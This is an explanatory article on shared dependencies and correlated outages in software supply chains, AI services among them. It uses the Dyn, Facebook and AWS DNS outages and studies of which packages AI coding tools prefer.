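# Single Points of Failure in AI-Assisted Software Supply Chains and the Lessons of DNS Outages

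## Shared dependencies and correlated outages: the background

A software supply chain is everything used to turn source code into a program and run it for users: the places that store the code, the ready-made code the program uses, the machines that build it and the services it calls while it runs. Few organisations own much of this. A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job. A *shared dependency* is a service, package or platform that many separate systems need. When a component that is both fails, it causes a *correlated outage*, in which several systems fail at once, more often than they would if their failures were independent.

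A component can be a single point of failure without being widely shared, or the reverse. A clinic's only database server is a single point of failure only for that clinic. Thousands of firms may share one cloud provider, but a firm that keeps a working copy of its system elsewhere loses little when the provider goes down.

### From source code to user

Suppose two programmers maintain a small web application, a booking site for a dental practice. An AI model answers patients' questions in the site's chat window. The programmers keep the source code on a code host such as GitHub, which stores every version and lets them merge their changes. They write some of the code and leave the rest to a coding agent, an AI system that edits code, runs commands and proposes changes with little human direction.

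Programmers rarely write a calendar or a login form from scratch, so the application uses packages of reusable code from a package registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). The programmers might name thirty packages, but those depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and the full list can run to several hundred. Engineers call the indirect ones transitive dependencies. A lockfile records the exact version of every package so that next month's build uses the same code as today's. It doesn't contain the packages themselves, so a build on a fresh machine still has to download them.

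A build platform, such as GitHub Actions, fetches the code and packages, runs the tests and puts the finished program on servers in a cloud region. The Uptime Institute defines a region as a geographical location containing several availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres, usually with separate power and networking. A patient who types in the site's name needs the Domain Name System (DNS) to find it. The pictures and fixed pages usually come from a content delivery network, which keeps copies on servers close to users. If the patient opens the chat window, the application sends the question to another company's AI service.

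Some of these entries hide a common owner. GitHub runs the code host and the build platform, and it owns npm as well.

The services also differ in when they are needed. Programmers need the code host, registry and build platform only to produce a new release, so patients can keep booking while all three are down. The outage becomes a problem if the site has a bug that must be fixed that afternoon. The region, DNS and the content delivery network have to work every minute. The AI service belongs to both groups because it supports both the coding agent and the chat window. A registry outage can also affect the live site if new servers download packages each time they start, because the site then can't add servers to meet demand on a busy day.

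*Availability*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, calls a dependency *hard* if its interruption directly interrupts the system that calls it, and *soft* if the application can compensate. DNS is a hard dependency. The chat window should be a soft one, since the site could hide it and show a telephone number, but the programmers may have made it hard without noticing. If the booking form waits for the chat service to load, a slow AI model makes the form slow too. Google's *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin et al., 2017) advises against waiting for noncritical services, so that they "don't accidentally become critical".

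### How DNS turns a name into an address

DNS translates the names people remember into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another on the internet. Its directory is a hierarchy, with a root at the top, then top-level domains such as .com, then names such as example.com, and it is divided among servers at each level. The RFC Editor's 2024 DNS terminology document defines an *authoritative server* as one that holds the content of its part of the directory locally and can answer without querying any other server. A *resolver* is a program that extracts such answers in response to a client's request.

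The patient's laptop has only a stub resolver, which cannot do the whole search, so it sends the name to a recursive resolver. The patient's internet provider probably runs this resolver, though Google and Cloudflare also offer public ones. If the recursive resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the authoritative servers for example.com, which return the address. The recursive resolver passes the address to the laptop and keeps a copy.

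The resolver may keep the copy for the record's *time to live*, a number of seconds after which it should go back to the source. If the authoritative servers fail, resolvers that already hold the answer keep giving it out, so a record with a time to live of one hour disappears from the internet gradually over that hour. A long time to live therefore gives the operator more time to respond, but it also delays the repair. When the programmers point the name at a backup server, some patients will still reach the failed one until the old copies expire. Resolvers store negative answers too, so a name deleted by mistake can stay missing for a while after it is restored. The time to live is only a maximum, and some resolver operators shorten it, while some servers ignore it.

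Almost every connection begins with a DNS lookup, so faults in other systems often appear as DNS errors. *Is it really always the DNS?* (2025), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, distinguishes failures inside DNS from failures that DNS exposes. It puts the October 2025 Amazon outage, in which Amazon's own automation removed DNS data, in the second group.

### Why a running service can be impossible to change

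Cloud services are also divided internally in a way that a list of suppliers does not show. The *control plane* creates, configures and routes resources, for example by launching a server, creating a storage area or editing a DNS record. The other part, which AWS calls the *data plane*, does the customer's work, such as running the server, returning stored files and answering DNS queries. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the control plane is more likely to fail because its work involves more steps. To launch one server, it must find a physical machine with room, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add security rules, whereas a server that is already running does not depend on these steps.

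So a control-plane outage may leave the dental site working normally. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* notes that a DNS record can keep resolving while the interface for changing it is down. The practice runs into trouble when it tries to use its emergency plan. "If the region fails, start servers in another one and change the DNS record" requires two control-plane actions, and other customers of the failed region may be attempting the same two at the same time. AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* recommends that failover, the move from a failed component to a backup, rely on data-plane functions wherever possible. BTW Media also notes that the control planes of several worldwide AWS services, including public DNS, each sit in a single region, often US-East-1. A company with no servers there can still need that region to change its settings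 for those services.

### Three meanings of "AI-generated dependency"

An AI-generated dependency is one that exists because of AI, and the phrase covers three things that fail for different reasons.

A shared dependency can be a package that an AI tool chose. For example, programmers ask their coding agent for appointment reminders, and the agent adds a messaging package. The package is ordinary and would still be in the application if every AI company closed. Programmers used to pick packages from search results, colleagues' advice and habit. If many of them now ask the same few models, and those models favour the same package, one bad release breaks applications made by unrelated developers. How much the models narrow the choice still has to be measured.

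Coding agents can also overload shared platforms. They can save code, start builds and download packages far faster than the two programmers could, and all customers share the platforms' capacity. A surge from other people's agents could then delay the dental site's release even if its own programmers never used AI. GitHub's outages in 2026 are the obvious place to look for this effect. A lockfile doesn't help, because the versions are correct but the platform is too busy to deliver them.

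The third meaning is an AI service that software or its developers need, like the ones behind the chat window and the coding agent. Researchers on finance and insurance have taken up this meaning. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, observes that firms building on the same few models acquire a shared dependency that no one firm can see from its own position. For example, the dental practice knows which model answers its patients, but probably not which model its payment company uses.

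*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists the small number of model providers as one single point of failure and the three largest clouds, which supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that such agents run on, as another. It also says that most application developers keep live backups with a different model provider, so one provider's failure would not take down every application. But according to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the infrastructure that the model companies depend on is even more concentrated than the model companies are. A backup provider offers less protection if it runs in the same cloud region as the main one, because an outage there could affect both.

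### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time in which a system works. At 99.9% a service may be down for 8 hours and 45 minutes a year, which sounds tolerable. Now suppose that the booking site needs five services, each available 99.9% of the time, and that they fail independently. The site works only while all five work, so the probabilities multiply:

A = A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄ × A₅ = 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

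The site is up 99.5% of the time, which means it is down for about 44 hours a year, not counting outages caused by its programmers' mistakes.

A component that several dependencies share counts only once in the calculation. If the build platform and the AI service both run in the same region, the region is one factor in the product, because its failure stops the site by either route. Treynor and colleagues also work backwards from a service's availability target to the availability its dependencies need. A service that aims for 99.99% can be down for 53 minutes a year, and five critical dependencies at 99.999% would account for 26 of those minutes. This is why Google's rule of thumb is that a critical dependency should offer one more nine of availability than the service that needs it.

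AWS's *Availability with dependencies* describes the multiplied figure as accurate only to an order of magnitude, since the inputs are estimates or contractual promises, and suppliers often do better than they promise. The calculation also assumes that the services fail independently, which overstates downtime if their failures overlap and the system needs all of them at once. If the five services always failed at the same moments, the site would be down 0.1% of the time instead of 0.5%. Overlapping failures are harmful when one service is meant to back up another, because the backup is then down when it is needed.

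Suppose the site can use either of two AI services, each available 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that a given service is down, here 0.01. If the failures are independent, both are down with probability q² = 0.0001, so at least one is available 99.99% of the time. Each service is down for about 88 hours a year, but both are down together for only about 53 minutes. People use this calculation to justify redundancy, but it nearly always overstates availability. Treynor and colleagues say of copies in the real world that "the correlation is never zero".

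Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model as a simple correction for *common causes*, which are single events or defects that make several components fail, including components meant to back each other up. In the model, β is the share of each component's failures that come from a common cause. A pair of redundant components fails either when a common cause disables both or when both happen to fail on their own.

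Probability that both are down = βq + ((1−β)q)²

If β is 0.1, unavailability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or 0.001081. Availability drops from 99.99% to about 99.89%, and annual downtime rises from 53 minutes to nine and a half hours.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Availability of the pair | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 99.98% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 99.89% | 9.5 hours |
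| 50% | 99.50% | 44 hours |
| 100% | 99.00% | 88 hours |

At 10%, the common cause accounts for almost nine of the nine and a half hours. Adding a third AI service with the same weakness would reduce the total by only about 40 minutes. Jones (2025) states in the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of redundancy brings the probability of total failure below that of the common cause.

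The figure of one tenth also comes from Jones, who gives it as a typical share. It lies at the top of the 1% to 10% range that Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives for industrial sensors under the safety standard IEC 61508. Neither number describes cloud services, so 10% is a starting guess for software, and the true value for a badly chosen pair could be much higher. The model is also crude in that it allows only for one component failing or the whole group failing, as NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, explains. This doesn't matter for a pair, which has no intermediate case. Nuclear analysts mostly use finer models for larger groups, but according to the handbook, this one is still useful where data on common causes are scarce, as they are for most software teams.

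One can at least tell whether β is likely to be large. Rausand separates the root cause, which is why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which is why several failed together. Coupling factors are found by looking for similarities, such as the same software, maintenance staff, procedures or building. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) recounts that when fire destroyed a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud in 2021, some customers also lost their backups because these were in the same building. Distance alone gives poor protection, however. The Uptime Institute describes an AWS outage in which a whole region failed, including three availability zones, and Treynor and colleagues suggest that two different systems near each other may be safer than the same system in two distant places.

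### The same average, a different worst day

Sharing a dependency also changes how many systems fail together, and it can do this even if each firm's own outage record stays the same.

If 1,000 firms are each down on 1% of days and fail independently, about 10 are down on a typical day. The number is usually between 4 and 16. A day with 30 firms down would come less than once in a thousand years, and a day with none about once in sixty years. If all 1,000 instead share a critical dependency that causes all of their outages, they are all down on the same 1% of days, and none is down on the rest. The average is still 10 firms a day, and each firm is still down between three and four days a year.

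A firm that looks only at its own log can't tell whether its outages are isolated or shared with other firms, and it has little reason to pay to make them less correlated. Its customers can tell the difference, because a patient who finds one dental practice offline can ring another unless every practice is offline. Insurers notice too, because their business relies on claims arriving separately. Lopez and Nkameni therefore model cloud failure in two regimes, one with isolated interruptions and one in which all of a provider's customers stop at once, for the same length of time. They add a recovery period after the provider comes back, while customers restore data, restart applications and check that their records agree. The provider's availability figure excludes that time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result for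 financial firms whose AI agents all call one model: as reliance becomes more concentrated, the minimum level of system-wide risk rises instead of averaging out. Its parameters are illustrative, so the result supports the qualitative argument but doesn't estimate the size of the risk.

The example doesn't show that the 1,000 firms should each run their own servers, because it held the failure rate fixed, and a large provider may well fail less often than what a small firm would build. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), written for the EU's financial markets regulator, points out that cloud providers invest heavily in security. If the shared provider is down one day in 1,000 instead of one in 100, each firm is down a tenth as often, and the average falls from ten firms a day to one. The worst day still has all 1,000 down, but it comes once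 in nearly three years instead of three or four times a year.

Whether that trade is good for society depends on how harm grows with the number of firms down at once. If 1,000 simultaneous outages are 1,000 times as bad as one, any improvement in reliability is a gain. If harm grows with the square of the number of firms down, sharing reduces total harm only if the provider fails about ninety times less often than the firms did. In the stylised model by Asensio and colleagues, providers must also be significantly more resilient than the firms they serve. Mir (2026) goes further in *Outage Chaos*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation after a run of outages at Microsoft, Apple, banks, courts and airlines, and argues that a resilient internet is possible only if reliance on a few cloud companies ends. That may be right for the economy as a whole but poor advice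 for the dental practice, whose realistic alternative is an on-site server and two programmers who do not work overnight.

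## What three DNS failures showed

DNS outages are useful for studying how shared providers fail because engineers and researchers have described them in unusual detail. In 2016 attackers overwhelmed a company that answered DNS queries for many popular websites. In 2021 a maintenance command cut Facebook off from the internet. In October 2025 an automated system at Amazon deleted the address of one of its own databases. A second DNS provider would have solved the problem only in 2016, though people tend to call all three DNS outages.

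### The attack on Dyn

Dyn ran authoritative DNS servers for other companies. On 21 October 2016, attackers overwhelmed those servers with traffic from many machines at once, in a distributed denial-of-service attack. Much of the traffic came from devices such as cameras and home routers infected with Mirai, malicious software that lets an attacker control them as a group, or botnet. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces the botnet's growth to a peak of 600,000 infected devices. According to *Dyn.com Attack Analysis (21st October)*, a repost of Dyn's own findings, the attack traffic used port 53, which also carries ordinary DNS queries. Dyn couldn't close the port without blocking those queries too.

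eWeek's *Why Massive DNS Attack Didn't Shut Down Internet* puts the first wave between about 7:10 and 9:20 a.m., US Eastern time, and the second between 11:52 a.m. and 1 p.m. Dyn said that it stopped a third wave without harm to customers. At the height of the attack, as Kephart reported in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn’s DNS Infrastructure*, about three quarters of the places from which the monitoring firm ThousandEyes tests the internet got no answer from Dyn.

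The websites' servers were working, but visitors could no longer find their addresses. Stored DNS answers kept some sites reachable for some users until those answers expired. *A quick look at the attack on Dyn* (Candela, 2016) lists Twitter, Reddit, Spotify, Netflix, PayPal and GitHub among the affected services. Programmers therefore had difficulty reaching GitHub, their code host, because of a DNS company with which they had no contract.

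Some sites that did not use Dyn directly also went down. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, give the example of Pinterest, which depended on Dyn through the content delivery network Fastly. In slides for a talk on the same study, Kashaf and colleagues give a total of 178,000 affected domains.

Dyn had trouble judging the size of the attack. Its chief strategy officer first spoke of tens of millions of internet addresses, but the company later estimated up to 100,000 malicious machines, as NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of ‘complex and sophisticated’ cyberattacks* reports. Dyn explained that a retry storm had made the number look larger. Resolvers that got no answer had resent their queries, and this legitimate traffic added to the load.

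Some large customers kept Dyn and added a backup. Twitter, for instance, set up its own DNS servers alongside Dyn's. By 2020, 17% of the 100 most popular websites used Dyn, but only 2% depended on it alone. Across the 100,000 most popular sites, Dyn's share fell from 2% to 0.6%. Leaving Dyn did not necessarily make a site safer, since a site that moved to another single provider had the same weakness.

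### Few websites added a backup

Kashaf and colleagues studied whether websites in general had learned from the attack. They distinguish a provider's *concentration* from its *impact*, which market-share figures mix together. Concentration is the number of websites that use the provider, directly or through another supplier. Impact is the number that would lose the service without that provider, because they have no alternative. If 100 sites use Dyn and 20 of them also have another DNS provider, Dyn's concentration is 100 and its impact is 80. The researchers say each of those 80 sites has a *critical dependency* on Dyn.

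They looked up who supplied DNS, content delivery and security certificates to the 100,000 most popular sites in the Alexa ranking of January 2020. To measure change, they also compared 2016 and 2020 data for the sites on a December 2016 list.

A DNS server's name doesn't always show whether it belongs to the site itself or to an outside supplier. YouTube's DNS servers, for example, have Google names, though the two are the same company. The researchers combined several clues, including the names on a site's security certificate and the administrative records of its DNS. When they checked 100 random sites by hand, the combined method made no mistakes, whereas the administrative records alone were right only 56% of the time. They left out the 18% of sites they couldn't classify.

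In 2020, 89% of the sites used an outside DNS provider, and 85% depended on just one. Among the top 100, the figures were 49% and 28%. Small sites probably can't afford their own DNS infrastructure, but that doesn't explain why so few paid for a second provider.

The comparison with 2016 shows little sign that sites learned a lesson, except for the highest-ranked ones. The table gives each change as a percentage of sites.

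| Change from 2016 to 2020 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from own DNS to a single outside provider | 0.0 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Moved from a single outside provider to own DNS | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Dropped a backup | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Added a backup | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Net change in critical dependency | −2.0 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +4.7 |

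Across the whole list, as many sites dropped a backup as added one. The baseline dates from December 2016, two months after the attack, so the comparison misses customers that added a second provider within days. But Dyn served only about 2% of these sites, so the comparison can't have missed many changes unless many sites that had never used Dyn also reacted within weeks.

Meanwhile, the DNS market became more concentrated. The number of providers needed to cover 80% of the sites fell from 2,705 in 2016 to 54 in 2020. Outages at the three largest could take down 40% of the sites in 2020, up from 29.3%, and Cloudflare alone accounted for 23%. Content delivery became slightly less concentrated, with five companies covering 80% of its users instead of three.

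The study found that many websites depend on DNS providers indirectly, through their certificate authorities. A certificate authority issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. A browser may ask the authority whether it has revoked a site's certificate, and the browser needs DNS to find the authority. About a third of the sites used certificates from DigiCert, which relied on a single DNS company, DNSMadeEasy. Counting such indirect dependencies raises DNSMadeEasy's impact from 1% of sites to 25%, and the share of sites that three DNS providers could take down from 40% to 72%.

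The 72% is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that a visitor can't load the page if the revocation check fails, and many browsers load it anyway when they get no reply. The 40% doesn't depend on this assumption. The researchers didn't measure how much spare capacity each provider had, so both figures show how much damage a provider's failure would cause, but not how likely that failure was.

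The paper also covered 200 leading US hospitals. About half used an outside DNS provider, and nine in ten of those had no second provider.

Newer measurements don't repeat the test for a backup. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) tracked one million domains from December 2022 to March 2023 and found that ten providers hosted the DNS records of 30% of them on average, with a peak of 39%. This isn't evidence of a fall from the 2020 figures, because the 2023 list is ten times longer and includes far more obscure sites, and the study counts every customer of a provider, with or without an alternative. *Analysis of DNS Dependencies and their Security Implications in Australia* (2024) takes its figure of about 90% dependence on third parties from the 2020 study, so it doesn't independently confirm that result.

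### Facebook's missing routes

Facebook ran its own DNS, and its outage of 4 October 2021 involved no outside provider or attacker. Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. An engineer ran a command to assess spare capacity, and it disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Facebook declined to add to its published account when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so the details of the command and the bug are not public.

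Facebook's DNS servers sat in smaller facilities around the world and announced their addresses to other networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. As a safety mechanism, a DNS server withdrew its announcement if it couldn't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because users' requests then go to another. But with the whole backbone down, every facility failed the check and withdrew its announcements, so the DNS servers became unreachable from the internet while they were still running.

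In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx describe the outage as seen from Cloudflare's public resolver. Facebook's name stopped resolving there at around 15:50 UTC and came back at 21:20. In between, resolvers worldwide received 30 times their usual number of queries because apps retried automatically and people kept reloading. Martinho and Strickx concluded that the DNS failure was only the first symptom they had noticed. An outside DNS provider could have kept supplying addresses, but the data centres behind those addresses would still have been cut off.

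The repair took so long because the engineers needed the network to fix it. Both their normal access to the data centres and the separate emergency route for administrators were down. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The ISP Column (2021) reproduces an NBC News report in which an employee described colleagues as "just sort of standing around".

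Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where the buildings were hard to enter and the routers were hard to alter even with physical access. Facebook argues that the daily benefit of strong physical security outweighs a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable argument for the security, but it doesn't explain why emergency remote access failed along with normal access.

Even then the engineers couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They brought the load back gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, though no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

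### Amazon's empty record

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in US-East-1, its region in northern Virginia, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems. Amazon published a detailed explanation within three days, compared with four months after a similar event in 2023.

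The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database that many customers and other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through one DNS name for the region, which points to hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread requests over the database's servers. Amazon constantly adds and removes capacity, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of this software. The *Planner* regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each DNS name and the share of traffic each should get. The *Enactors* apply the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in three availability zones, so that the loss of one zone can't stop the updates.

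Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To keep the Enactors from changing the same name at once, Amazon gave each name a lock. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. That night one Enactor failed several times in a row, which was very unusual, and fell far behind. The rest went as follows, with Howard's illustrative plan numbers:

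1. The slow Enactor picked up plan 110, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and started on its list of names.
2. While it waited for locks, the Planner wrote dozens of newer plans, and a fast Enactor applied plan 145 to every name.
3. The fast Enactor then began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor at last got the lock for the main regional name and pointed it at plan 110. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
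5. The clean-up deleted plan 110. The regional name now led to no address at all.

The next update should have repaired this within moments. But each update also saved a record of the previous plan so that an operator could go back to it, and the code failed if that plan no longer existed. Having three Enactors protected Amazon against the loss of a zone, but all three ran the same code, so the same fault left them all stuck.

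DNS answered outside queries without reporting an error, but its replies contained no addresses. Inside Amazon, hundreds of alarms went off, obscuring the one that pointed directly at the cause. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source. Many of their repair tools depended on a working Enactor, so they had to fix the tools first. Howard also regretted that Amazon had named every record with a long random identifier, which suits machines but slowed down tired people reading the names at night.

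The engineers restored the records by hand two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. Customers then regained access over about 15 minutes, as stored copies of the empty answer expired. The region took nearly twelve more hours to recover.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The regional name loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the fault to DynamoDB's DNS records |
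| 2:25 a.m. | DNS records restored; server launches still failing |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit requests and begin selective restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | Launches begin to succeed, but a backlog delays network settings |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Server launches fully normal |
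| 2:20 p.m. | Container services, the last on Amazon's main timeline, recover |

The delay came from a backlog of expired leases. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, keeps a short-term lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Without a lease, EC2 won't start a new virtual server on that machine. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases across the region lapsed during the night. When DynamoDB came back, the lease managers tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. These retries kept the lease managers too overloaded to make progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they cut the incoming requests and restarted some of the lease managers to empty their queues.

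New servers then started without a working network connection, because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog. Load balancers used by Amazon's customers ran health checks on these servers before the settings had arrived, removed the servers when they failed, and put them back when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which began to take whole availability zones out of service although much of the equipment was healthy. Engineers ended the connection errors by turning off automatic failover. As at Facebook, an automatic response designed for a local fault had removed working capacity during a widespread one.

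Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, which illustrates the difference between the control plane, which launches servers, and the data plane, which keeps them running. A booking site in US-East-1 that didn't use DynamoDB could have stayed up if its load balancer kept working and it didn't need new servers for the morning rush.

Using other regions gave customers only partial protection. AWS reports that customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes to and from Virginia arrived late. But some customers outside Virginia couldn't sign in to Amazon's management website. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region with one common type of login, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia.

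Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a system that supplied account data was returning incorrect data. Amazon had designed the site to ignore that system if it didn't respond, but hadn't planned for incorrect responses. The Stack points out that after an outage in 2021, Amazon had promised a support system that would run across several regions.

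InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) describes the debate that followed over multi-region designs and leaving the public cloud. According to Howard's talk, every region ran the same DNS software, so the bug could have struck any of them at any time. Amazon switched the automation off worldwide that morning and had a fix in every region by 28 October. A customer with servers in two regions had separate buildings and power supplies, but both regions had the same bug until the fix.

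### Was DNS to blame?

The engineers Paul Tagliamonte and Jonathon Belotti, whose case APNIC sets out, object to the habit of blaming DNS for such outages. Tagliamonte's test is to replace "DNS" with "key value store mapping a name to an ip", meaning any lookup table from names to addresses. If the explanation still makes sense, DNS wasn't the cause. The explanation of Amazon's outage does still make sense, since buggy automation could have emptied any lookup table. Howard stressed that Route 53 had behaved "completely normally". Tagliamonte cites a Slack outage as one that DNS did cause, because Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers interpreted the rules for signed DNS records differently and gave different answers.

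Belotti examines how several weaknesses coincided and how Amazon builds its services on its own products. Howard's account supports the second point. Other Amazon teams use DynamoDB for the kind of lock that the Enactors needed, but DynamoDB's engineers couldn't, because they would have needed DynamoDB to repair DynamoDB. They built the lock from Route 53 records instead. The lease manager had no similar way to avoid depending on DynamoDB.

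The objection is useful because organizations choose safeguards based on what they think caused an outage. A second DNS provider would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because the same automation would have sent it the same empty record.

Still, Tagliamonte's test excludes too much. In the Dyn attack, the DNS servers themselves failed, and a second set would have kept sites reachable. But "Attackers flooded the lookup table that held the addresses of Twitter and GitHub" also makes sense, so by the test the attack wasn't a DNS failure either. In untitaker's discussion *It's NOT always DNS*, one reader replied that if the system behind your DNS breaks, the problem is your DNS, even if the protocol is fine. Karl Auerbach (2025), writing on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates internet names, adds that DNS gets much of its strength from caching, but that caching causes trouble when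 a service's location may change within seconds. Amazon's customers had a mild form of this problem when they waited for the empty answers to expire.

"DNS" therefore describes where these failures became visible but doesn't fully explain them. Neither does "race condition", the name for a fault that depends on the order in which two processes act. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the race between the Enactors only exposed the real bug, which was that they halted when the previous record was missing. On Amazon's published account, accidentally deleting that record would have caused the same outage. Without the halt, the race would have caused a brief interruption. The argument is persuasive, but Amazon's list of changes only partly addresses it. Amazon promises to fix the race and protect against incorrect plans, but the list doesn't mention whether the Enactors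 can now survive a missing record.

### What carries over to code hosts, registries and AI services

The distinction between concentration and impact applies to any supplier. A team can list the services it uses, mark those for which it has a working alternative, and then ask each supplier which services that supplier depends on. The last step matters because a list of Pinterest's own suppliers would not have shown its exposure to Dyn. It matters for backups too. Kashaf and colleagues give the example of a website that uses several content delivery networks, all of which use the same DNS company.

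Facebook and Amazon both lost time because their repair tools needed the thing they were meant to repair. A small software team can have the same problem. Suppose the dental site has a serious bug while GitHub is down. The code is on GitHub, the build runs there, the emergency instructions may be in a file there, and the programmers may be used to asking a coding agent to find the fault. APNIC compares recovery from this kind of failure to the "black start" of an electricity grid, in which a small petrol generator supplies enough power to start a bigger one. The dental practice's equivalent might be a recent copy of the code and packages on a laptop, login details that work without GitHub, and a programmer who has deployed a release by hand before.

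Automatic failover needs a limit on how much capacity it may remove. A health check usually tests the path to a component as well as the component itself, so when every component fails its check at the same moment, the path is a likely cause. Amazon's remedy was to cap the capacity that one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

A backup that starts only when the main service stops responding won't help when that service responds incorrectly. DNS lookups for DynamoDB returned an empty answer without an error, and the support site accepted bad account data. AI services are especially prone to this kind of failure because a model can return fluent but useless text at normal speed, so checking only whether the chat window returned an answer is a weak test.

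Stored copies can keep services running temporarily during a fault, but they also hide the fault while it spreads. In December 2024 OpenAI installed monitoring software that overloaded the control plane of most of its large server clusters, and its internal DNS depended on that control plane. According to the company's report, which Willison (2024) quotes, stored DNS records kept services running at first, but services began to fail over the next 20 minutes as the records expired. Stored packages give a build similar protection against a registry outage. An AI service gains much less from stored answers, because users seldom ask the same question in the same words. Stored copies can also preserve mistakes. In 2016 the certificate authority GlobalSign wrongly marked valid certificates as revoked, and stored copies of the error kept affecting websites for over a week.

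DNS and AI services differ in how easily a provider can be replaced. DNS has a common standard, so two competing companies can serve identical records for the same name. The domain's owner lists both companies' servers, and a resolver that gets no reply from one tries another. Nobody has to rewrite the application, and the visitor doesn't need to know which company answered.

Most other shared services offer only part of this. Git, which records versions of code on GitHub and similar hosts, lets every programmer keep a full copy of the code, but the reviews, access rights and build instructions belong to the platform. A second package registry can supply identical files if someone copied them there beforehand, but it can't publish new releases on behalf of the original. AI services are the hardest case because two of them may accept requests in the same format and still give different answers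 to the same patient.

Even a good standard doesn't produce backups on its own. In 2020, only about 5% of the popular sites that used an outside DNS provider had any backup for it. Some couldn't add a second provider, because Cloudflare's protection against attacks required all DNS traffic to pass through its own network. Others would have found the setup awkward, though it involves copying little more than a few short records. Setting up a backup AI service takes more work, because the programmers also have to check whether its answers are good enough to give to patients.

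## Finding the packages that AI tools chose

The dental site's two programmers chose their DNS provider and cloud region and could probably name both from memory. Few programmers could name the several hundred packages in their lockfile, some of which a coding agent may have added while fixing something else. Several studies offer evidence on whether AI coding tools steer everyone towards the same packages.

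### Do AI tools favour the same few packages?

AI tools seem to choose the same packages when they start a project from nothing. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight AI models 525 small Python tasks and told them to use an external library (here, another word for a package) without saying which. All eight relied heavily on NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which handle numbers, tables and charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The researchers also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five new projects. For a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy at least 99 times out of 100. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer rival whose popularity was growing faster.

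The paper also stresses that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads. That comparison proves little, because the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34. The better evidence is how often the models chose the same few libraries. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5, are now old.

The packages that AI tools choose most often are mostly reputable. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) put 112 Python questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow to six models. The median third-party package in the answers was nearly eight years old, had about 7,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) and depended on one other package. Such a package is often a good choice for a team, but if it fails, all its users fail together, as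 with a large cloud provider.

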